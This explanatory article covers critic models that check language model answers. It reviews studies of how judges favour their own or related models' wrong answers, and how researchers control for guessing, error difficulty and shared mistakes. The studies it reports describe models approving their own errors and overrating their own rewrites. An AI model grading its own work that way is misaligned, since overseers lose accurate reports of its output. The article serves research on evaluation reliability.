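# Training critic models to find errors in language model answers without self-preference bias

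## What a critic model does and why it is trained separately

A critic model is a language model that developers train to find errors in another language model's answers. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and people often ask them questions whose answers they cannot check themselves. The critic therefore reads the answer before the person does and marks the errors. Researchers call the answering model the generator and the critic's written output a critique. Refinement is the step in which the generator rewrites its answer after reading the critique.

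In an invented example, a user asks when the Harlow Street library reopened after a flood, and a search program fetches two documents. According to Document 1, a council notice, the flood closed the library in March 2019. According to Document 2, a newspaper item, the reading room reopened in June 2020 and the rest of the building in January 2021. The generator answers, "The library closed in March 2019. The whole building reopened in June 2020." A good critique would read, "The answer is wrong. 'The whole building reopened in June 2020' is unsupported. Document 2 gives that date for the reading room only, and January 2021 for the rest. Give both dates." This critique contains a verdict, the location of the error, a reason and a suggested fix. The verdict alone would not show which of the answer's two sentences to change.

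Critique formats vary. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) prompts its critic to list at most five errors, each with a quotation of no more than ten words from the faulty passage and one short sentence on what is wrong. That critic has an easier task than most because it also receives a correct solution and is told that the answer is wrong.

### Four techniques

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far, and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its numerical weights to make the target text more probable. For a critic, each example contains a question q, documents D, an answer y and a target critique c, and training minimises the sum of −log p(c | q, D, y) over the examples.

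Preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs for the same input, with the better one marked, and trains the model to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The rule might compare the critic's verdict with a known label. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the reward depends on the revision that the generator produces after reading the critique.

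Retrieval-augmented generation uses a search program to fetch documents and add them to the prompt for the generator to use, without changing the generator's weights. As the library case shows, a model can have the right document in its prompt and still misreport it.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a critic reads 200 answers, of which 80 are wrong.

| | Critic flags | Critic passes | Total |
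|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Correct answers | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Total | 84 | 116 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, here 60/80 or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, 24/120 or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 60/84 or 71%.

Precision also depends on how often the generator is wrong, so a critic that looks useful on a weak generator can raise too many false alarms on a strong one. If only 20 of 200 answers are wrong, the same critic will flag 15 wrong answers and 36 correct ones. Its precision falls to 29%, although it still catches 75% of wrong answers and flags 20% of correct ones.

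Papers often define a "positive" the opposite way. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an answer that the checking model accepts, so its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the model accepts, or 100% minus the detection rate as defined here.

### Early critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large experiment with model-written critiques aimed at helping people. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models on critiques that people had written of short summaries. They then asked human labelers to list the flaws in new summaries, with or without eight model-written critiques to draw on. Labelers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Because they might simply have been accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers also tested summaries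 written to contain a hidden flaw. Assisted labelers found that flaw 45% of the time and unassisted ones 27%. The share of critiques that the summary's author judged valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without).

A year later Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used neither people nor training. One model answers, criticises its answer under a second prompt and rewrites it under a third, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but they barely rose on mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. Mathematics gained little because the critiques missed errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics items was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain on mathematics grew to more than five points, so the models could repair some errors that they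 did not detect. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that self-correction without outside feedback sometimes made answers to reasoning tasks worse.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Shepherd, a critic with 7 billion parameters (small even then), on discussions from Stack Exchange and Reddit. They treated the post as the question, a comment as the answer and a reply to that comment as the critique. They kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if it had a higher vote score than the answer, and added 1,317 examples from expert annotators. With GPT-4 as the judge, Shepherd's critiques won 53% to 87% of comparisons on average, depending on the competing model, and human raters put them about level with ChatGPT's. These results measure which critiques the judges preferred, which is weaker evidence that Shepherd finds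 errors than a detection rate would be.

### The circularity argument

The objection to letting a generator check itself, as Self-Refine does, is that the same weights produce both the answer, sampled from p(y | q, D), and the critique, sampled from p(c | q, D, y). If training has left a false belief in those weights, it shapes both the answer and the critique. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *AlignRAG* to motivate a dedicated critic. Saunders and colleagues had earlier made the simpler argument that a model that understood its flaws could perhaps have avoided them.

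The standard argument that a model can catch its own errors is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes a minute, while solving one takes much longer. Sampling provides a second reason. A model that usually answers a question correctly will occasionally sample a wrong answer, even though it assigns the right one a higher probability, and a second look can catch the mistake.

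So the argument depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it, which varies by task. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics. For factual questions, a checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the answerer. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the same split in Google's PaLM-2 models. Larger models were better than smaller ones at judging their own answers to school mathematics problems, but on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models of every size performed at about chance.

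More direct evidence comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the same model solve them again without seeing its earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, it made the same error or a compatible one. The six models were small and open, and reading a scan differs from reading a document, so the figure may not carry over to text. But it shows that hiding a model's earlier answer can do little to stop it from repeating its errors.

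Separate training changes the critic's distribution by showing it many errors with explanations of why they are wrong. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls circularity the primary challenge of self-critique and cites evidence that a separately trained critic improves reasoning. Saunders and colleagues, however, deliberately trained one model to both generate and critique answers, so that the critic would have whatever knowledge the generator had. A small separate critic may well have less. Using a different model also doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

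### What happens when the loop repeats

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied self-refinement over up to ten rounds. A model translated a sentence, listed the errors in its translation and rewrote it. The procedure kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error took off one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. Bias was the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the texts.

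In Yoruba-to-English translation, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 over ten rounds and Gemini's rose from 9.62 to 17.6, with a graduate student's scores for a sample of 50 used as the true scores. GPT-4 first translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes." Both GPT-4 and the human scored this −11. After two rewrites, the translation still described four rats developing diabetes, and the human again scored it −11, but GPT-4 scored it 0. Across the test sentences, the English became more fluent but the translations did not become more accurate.

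Some of this growth would occur even if the scorer did not favour its own output. A scorer that makes random errors will overrate some rewrites, and a procedure that keeps only rewrites with rising scores will tend to keep those. The same effect probably contributes to another result in the paper. When LLaMA2-7B chose the best of its own translations by its own score, the bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. The paper uses "self-bias" to mean overrating output relative to its true quality. Self-preference bias, the subject of the later experiments, is narrower and means judging one's own output more favourably than equally good output from another model.

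Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 critiques from an outside program that could see the correct translation but reported only the location, type and severity of each error. In two rewrites, GPT-4 corrected "rats" to "four-month-old mice", and the human score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 had therefore been able to fix the sentence all along, but needed outside feedback to do it. A critic in ordinary use has no correct translation to consult, so this result is closer to an upper limit on a critic's benefit than a forecast of it.

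### Three reasons a wrong answer gets through

A critic may pass a wrong answer because it passes nearly everything. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as checkers of programming feedback, using 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The checkers recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but less than 25% of the invalid ones. Wang and colleagues observed that Alpaca, an early open model, also praised almost every answer it was given. This leniency is not self-preference, since it applies to answers from any source. Plain accuracy can hide it, because if nine in ten answers are correct, a critic that approves them all scores 90%.

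Missing knowledge is a separate problem from bias. Without document 2 in the library case, even an impartial critic could not learn about January 2021. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a model judged less accurately between a repaired and an unrepaired answer when it could not have made the repair itself. Even after seeing the correct answer, critics in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) sometimes kept a mistaken belief, so the designers made the critic restate the correct answer before giving its reasons.

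A model sometimes fails to correct an error even though it has the knowledge to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same wrong statement either in the model's own earlier output or in the user's message. It defines the "blind spot" as the relative drop in the correction rate when the error appears in the model's own output. For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% in its own output has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the error is identical in both places, and neither can a model's preference for its own writing, because the researcher inserted the error. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the gap by 89.3%. Presenting the text as someone else's helped much less with errors the models had really made, of which they then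 caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A separate critic always reads the answer as someone else's text, so it gets this benefit automatically, but these results suggest the benefit is small.

That leaves a model's preference for its own text, which is the hardest to isolate. Jin and colleagues hid the source of each answer and started every check in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average, and all six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after a statistical adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how easily each generator's errors passed. This looks like favouritism, but a model could also accept its own error because it makes the same mistake when checking. If it misreads a scan both times and places the lesion on the left, it will judge its answer of "left" correct even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own.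 On a fresh attempt, 79.0% of errors recurred, which suggests that this happens often. To show self-preference, an experiment has to compare a model's own answer with a rival answer of known quality and control for the mistakes the model makes regardless of who wrote the text.

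## Measuring whether a model favours its own answers

Most experiments on self-preference use a language model as a judge. The judge reads a question and two unlabelled answers, one of which it wrote earlier, and picks the better one. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, ran an early version with news summaries. Models could tell their own summaries from others' and preferred their own, and the two tendencies were correlated.

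The correlation does not establish the cause. A judge might recognise its own text and reward it, or some property of the text might lead the judge to do both. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this property is familiarity. They measured it with perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token)), where p is the probability that the model gives each token in its context. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because it was sampled from those same probabilities. Judges favoured low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, so on this account a model's own answers benefit only because they are the most familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work that connects a text's likelihood with biased evaluation.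 However, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that the bias was more closely associated with self-recognition and answer length than with perplexity, so familiarity is probably only part of the explanation.

### A better model should prefer itself

A judge that always picks its own answer may have written the better answer every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from bias by using questions with answer keys, covering school and competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open models judged their own answers against those of seven fixed opponents. They judged every pair in both orders, because judges often favour an answer because of its position, and contradictory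 verdicts counted as ties.

The more accurate a model was, the more often it picked its own answer, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tasks. Most of these choices were right. For example, on MATH500 questions where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it picked its own answer. A raw self-preference rate therefore largely measures how accurate a model is.

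When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was the wrong one, however, the model still chose it 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. The two findings are compatible because such cases are rare. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 960 contested pairs and wrong in 40, and the judge chooses it in 930 of the pairs where it is right and 34 of those where it is wrong. Then 96% of the judge's choices of its own answer are correct, yet it chooses its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. Those 40 errors matter most for a critic, whose purpose is to catch them, but an average over all 1,000 pairs hides how often it misses them.

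### Splitting the bias into two parts

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, put this in a formula. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. Let LSP (legitimate self-preference) be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) the same probability when it is worse. The judge's overall rate of voting for itself is then Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. Bias is the amount by which this rate exceeds Acc, the rate that a perfect judge would show:

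Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term is how often the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is how often it wrongly rejects it. With Acc = 0.6, LSP = 0.9 and ILSP = 0.5, the judge picks its own answer 74% of the time but should do so 60% of the time. The first term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the second is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14.

Because the terms have opposite signs, they can cancel. If LSP drops to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the bias becomes −0.04, and the judge appears slightly biased against its own answers even though it still favours half of its wrong ones. The researchers therefore concentrate on ILSP.

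ILSP can make random guessing look like self-preference. A judge that chooses at random has an ILSP of 0.5 even though it favours neither answer. If its own answers are better only 20% of the time, the formula gives it a bias of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. Judges are also most likely to guess on the items that determine ILSP, because they have already answered those questions badly.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

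To remove the effect of guessing, Roytburg and colleagues had the judge repeat each comparison with its own losing answer replaced by another model's losing answer, keeping the question and the winning answer the same. Let s(own) be the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer, and s(other) the probability that it votes for the replacement. The surplus, s(own) − s(other), estimates how much the judge's authorship adds to the probability of its vote. Where several other models had lost on the same question, the researchers averaged s(other) over their answers. In the example above, a judge with an ILSP of 0.5 might vote for the replacements with probability 0.45. The surplus would then be 0.05, and uncertainty would account for 90% of the apparent self-preference.

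They reran four earlier studies in this way, covering 37,448 queries, nine datasets and 16 models. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. (The lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the 89.6% as a share of reported instances, but that is hard to square with half of the findings surviving.)

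The average conceals large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Surplus over others' inferior answers | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 48.1% | −1.5 points | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
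| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54.1%, compared with roughly 34% for other models' wrong answers. The 20.0% figure is the difference between the two in percentage points, and it is based on only 20 items. The 54.1% is well below the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset, perhaps partly because they counted final verdicts while Roytburg and colleagues averaged vote probabilities.

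The small Qwen model shows almost no surplus, while the large one shows a substantial surplus. On MMLU, the surplus rises with each increase in model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The control removes the effect of guessing, which accounts for most of a weak judge's errors, but it does not remove a strong judge's preference for its own errors. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger model will be a fairer critic of itself.

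On news summaries, the kind of task where Panickssery and colleagues first reported self-preference bias, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave other models' inferior summaries more support than their own. This reversal is only as reliable as the labels from GPT-5.2, a newer model that decided which summaries were inferior because there was no answer key. Negative results like these also raise the headline average of 89.6%. On MATH500, for example, seven of the eleven judges have reductions of more than 100%. The average therefore doesn't show how much of the bias would disappear for any particular model.

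The control can also overstate self-preference. It matches answers on whether they lost, but two losing answers can contain quite different mistakes. A judge may accept its own mistake because it makes the same mistake again while judging, as Jin and colleagues found with medical images, and this would appear in the surplus as self-preference. Excluding replacements from the judge's own model family raised the mean surplus only from 2.0 to 2.3 points, so leniency towards related models does not seem to distort the comparison much.

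Chen and colleagues found that having the judge reason at length before giving its verdict reduced its preference for its own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models showed more self-preference after reasoning.

### Measuring without an answer key

Many answers cannot be scored against a key, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used two outside models to score answers from 20 models on a ten-point scale. It kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. The study measured how often each judge picked its own answer from these pairs and subtracted a baseline from pairs that excluded its answers. It also dropped any judge that identified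 the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with a large quality gap, since a judge that guesses would look unbiased. More capable models often had more self-preference. Asking judges to compare answers on separate dimensions, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

The answers in these pairs are equal only according to the two scoring models. If both models miss a factual error, the test can treat a correct answer and a wrong one as equal. On deliberately difficult cases, the models' sorting matched that of human experts 79.8% of the time.

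Another approach keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract a reference score from the score that a judge gives its own answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of it, and every judge tested ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Because the judges all read the same text, differences in answer quality can't affect the comparison, though differences between judges still can. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored unlabelled texts and showed some self-preference on average, but it disappeared when the researchers removed two judges that discriminated poorly between texts.

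### A test for critics that read one answer at a time

A critic usually judges a single answer instead of choosing between several, so the counterpart of ILSP is its miss rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts (100% minus its detection rate). The same control applies, which means comparing the critic's miss rate on its own errors with its miss rate on matched errors by other models.

The wrong answers need to be matched because some errors are harder to spot than others. In the library example, a critic could easily miss "The whole building reopened in June 2020", since the document gives that date for the reading room, but it would easily catch "The library never closed." If a strong model tends to make the first kind of error and other models the second, it will miss more of its own errors even if it doesn't favour them. The tester should therefore pair wrong answers to the same question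 and, where possible, answers that make the same false claim. The critic should read each answer in a fresh conversation with no author named. For question x, let m(x, source) be 1 if the critic passes the wrong answer from that source and 0 if it flags it. Self-preference is then the average over questions of m(x, own) − m(x, other), with m(x, other) averaged over several other models.

Exact matches are often scarce, especially when the critic's errors are unusual. A second critic that wrote none of the answers can then measure how hard the two sets of errors are. In this invented example, critic A also wrote one set of answers, and critic N wrote neither:

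| | Misses on A's errors | Misses on B's errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Critic N | 35% | 25% | 10 points |

A misses its own errors 15 points more often than B's. N also misses A's errors more often than B's, by 10 points, so only 5 points are specific to A judging its own answers. Comparing A with N on A's errors alone, down the first column, would have given 10 points, because it counts A's general leniency as self-preference. The subtraction assumes that if some errors are harder for N, they are harder for A by a similar amount, so using several outside critics is safer than using one.

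The tester should run the same comparison on correct answers. A critic that passes more of its own answers, right or wrong, has a general preference for its own output. One that is lenient only towards its own errors is more likely repeating the misunderstanding that produced them. Jin and colleagues made this comparison with their six medical-image models. Models could favour their own correct answers, but on average they favoured their own wrong answers more strongly, which general self-preference cannot fully explain.

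Even a well-matched test can mix favouritism with repeated mistakes. If A repeats its own mistake when checking and N does not, the five points include the effect of that repetition. Using wrong answers that make the same false claim removes most of this effect, because A should then accept the claim from either author. The combined figure may be more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a critic, since a missed error does the same damage whatever caused it. Choosing a remedy still requires knowing the cause, because hiding the author doesn't give the critic knowledge it lacks.

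### The same error in the model's own turn

Tsui's blind-spot experiment matched the errors exactly by placing the same error in the model's own output and in the user's message. The average gap of 64.5% comes from three sets of errors: 286 in trivial questions, 1,313 inserted into school mathematics solutions and 448 that language models had actually made in mathematical solutions. The gap was similar (62.8%) for logic and object-tracking problems. Two commercial models also showed a gap, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

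Tsui traces the gap to training data. In five common datasets for training chat models, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Adding "Wait" after the error achieves something similar without training. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own output. With "Wait" added, it recovered from 86.8%, about as many as with reasoning switched on. Every test item contained an error, so these figures don't measure how often a model would doubt a correct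 answer.

The blind spot differs from self-preference. Tsui changed where the text appeared in the conversation but kept its author the same. The model also had to interrupt itself, because nobody asked it whether the text was right. A critic that receives the answer in a user's message with an instruction to find errors avoids both obstacles, even if the same model generated the answer. The blind spot is therefore a stronger reason to run the check as a separate request than to use a separate model.

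### Where the bias appears and where it does not

Pombal and colleagues report the largest bias in a one-answer setting. They asked 12 models to judge whether an answer met each of a list of yes-or-no requirements. A judge's miss rate was the share of failed requirements that it marked as met. They divided each judge's miss rate on its own answers by its average miss rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

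On LiveCodeBench, where each requirement is that a program passes a particular test, most ratios were above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. The judge had to work out what the program would do without running it. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct, so its ratio has a small denominator. Missing 20% of its own failures and 1% of others' would give a ratio of 20. The researchers also checked whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to spot, by grouping answers according to how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. The ratio was zero in the easiest group but still between 7 and 15 in the other three, so difficulty explains some of the effect but not most of it.

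The results were much weaker on IFEval, a set of instructions that a short program can check, such as using no commas. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but the highest was 1.47 and only two were statistically distinguishable from 1. On medical conversations, where the requirements include tone, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about four points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges, and Gemma-3-4B gave itself almost 11. The two Llama models showed no strong self-preference. Self-preference was greater on questions about communication and emergency referrals than on questions about accuracy.

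Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, asked models to find faulty steps in reasoning about sound recordings. Of the six models that served as both generators and critics, four scored lower on their own reasoning than on other models', and the two best critics among them had the largest gaps. The other two scored higher on their own. These results are weaker evidence of favouritism because the comparison isn't matched for difficulty, and a strong model's remaining errors may be subtle. The score also depends on how a critic treats correct steps, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the critic was lenient.

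In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. They took 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, each draft breaking an IFEval instruction, and found an edit for each that the official checking program confirmed as a repair. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a different model did the same in a new conversation. The writers rejected 15.3% of the edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the writers were, if anything, more willing to accept corrections.

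This design compares different judges. Outside judges rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of edits, depending on whose drafts they read, while judges reading their own drafts rejected between 13.7% and 17.5%. Strict outside judges could hide a moderate bias, and the researchers do not rule out effects below about 13 points. At the same variability, an interval of ±2.5 points would require roughly 800 drafts.

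An earlier pilot by the same researchers varied only the description of the draft. Models accepted 44.3% of good edits to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of edits to a draft by "another AI model". With only 35 edits to 11 drafts, the margin of error on this 0.8-point difference was about 9.5 points. Labels had a clear effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where the task was to score quality. All ten judges gave higher scores to texts labelled as their own than to texts labelled as another model's. Six of them both raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second.

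*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which controlled robots and then judged from camera images whether each of its actions had achieved its stated aim. On 400 actions labelled by people, Astra's verdicts were right 79.25% of the time, compared with 78.25% for Claude Fable 5.2, which judged the same actions as an outsider. Claude was slightly ahead on a measure that corrects for chance agreement (0.52 against 0.50). Astra therefore had no obvious handicap in judging itself, but the comparison is indirect. Overall accuracy combines misses with false alarms, and a more skilled judge could be lenient towards itself and still be as accurate as an outsider.

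The bias in these cases seems to depend on how the judge has to apply the standard, and not just on whether the standard is objective, since LiveCodeBench has an objective standard and produced the largest bias. Looking for a comma, as in IFEval, takes no reasoning that the answering model might have got wrong, and the two studies that used IFEval found little or no bias. Predicting what a program will do requires the judge to repeat much of the reasoning that went into writing it, so the judge can repeat an earlier misunderstanding. The robot judge had new evidence from a camera that showed what had happened after the action. Guey and Bougault's models were shown a specific repair and did not need to find the fault first. Judgments of tone depend partly on taste, and a model's taste will tend to agree with its own writing. The format also matters, as Pombal and colleagues found considerably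 more self-preference on IFEval when judges chose between two answers than when they assessed one.

This explanation is provisional, because no single experiment varies all of these features and the studies used different models. If it is right, the library answer is near the safe end, because the critic can compare one sentence with one document. An answer that draws a conclusion from ten documents would be closer to LiveCodeBench.

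### Disguising the author

If recognition causes self-preference, a judge that cannot recognise its own text should be fairer. Removing the model's name is not enough, because judges evidently do not need a label to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, by about 8%, although an increase would be the natural expectation.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the text before the judge compared two answers. Replacing a few words with synonyms predictably reduced self-preference. That fits both explanations of the bias, since unusual synonyms make a text harder to recognise and also raise its perplexity. But self-preference came back when they removed the differences in style between the answers more completely.

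Their explanation is that recognition and preference operate at many levels of meaning. A paraphrase changes an answer's wording but keeps its claims, argument and conclusion. When two answers sound alike, the judge can tell them apart only by this content, and it still favours its own reasoning. If it has wrongly learned that the whole library reopened in June 2020, it will favour the answer that agrees, whatever the style. Obfuscation can remove a preference for familiar phrasing, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge and the answer share.

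In some settings there may also be little favouritism to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the reading-comprehension part of Mahbub and Feng's setup, two of the three judges supported other models' wrong answers more than their own. Rewriting an answer can also obscure the error that a critic is supposed to find, as when a paraphrase turns "the whole building reopened" into "the library reopened".

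## Choosing the critic and the generators it learns from

To keep a critic from sharing the generator's mistakes, a developer can build it on a different model and train it on errors like those it will need to find. Both are difficult, because different models often make the same mistakes and the errors that are easiest to collect are also the easiest to detect.

### Models from the same family

A model family is a group of models that one company builds from related designs and data, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had human annotators and 12 judge models compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. When a pair included an answer from the judge itself or another model in its family, they measured how much more often the judge chose that answer than the annotators and control judges did.

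In nine of 12 combinations of judge and related generator, the excess was between 5.2 and 11.0 percentage points. The largest excess was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. The exceptions follow no obvious pattern. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0 points, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. The preference was strongest for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3), which are partly matters of taste. It was weakest for safety (1.7), although annotators rated 95% of pairs as ties on that criterion, which left little room for a preference to show.

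Lu and colleagues looked at right and wrong answers instead of preferences. They measured a check's value by its gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the 200-answer example, the critic accepts 116 answers, of which 96 (83%) are correct. The generator is right 60% of the time, so the gain is 23 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker and the generator came from different model families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

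Favouritism may not explain all of this. Qwen3 models checked their own work unprompted, with phrases such as "let me check", in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can find, a second check by the same model will find few more. Either explanation is a reason to choose a critic from another model family.

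### A shared teacher

Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers written by a larger one, the teacher. Models from different companies can be related in this way. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

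The preference leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a fraction of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20%. The researchers averaged this with the same figure for Gemini and its student. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the judge's connection to the teacher became looser:

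| The judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same company | 2.8% |

The two figures in the second row come from using the same or different prompts in the second stage of training. The effect is common, but the scores for GPT-4o paired with Llama were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%).

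The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. The teacher's influence is therefore detectable in the text. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% score, while preference optimisation using the teacher's choices gave 5.2%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

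A critic usually learns from critiques that a strong model wrote. If that model also wrote the generator's training data, the critic and the generator share a teacher. Li and colleagues did not test whether such a critic favours the generator's answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. A developer can reduce the risk by using a different teacher for the critic, but many companies do not disclose where their training data came from.

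### Different companies, same mistakes

Avoiding related models and shared teachers still leaves a larger problem, which is that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Helm is a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, so random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

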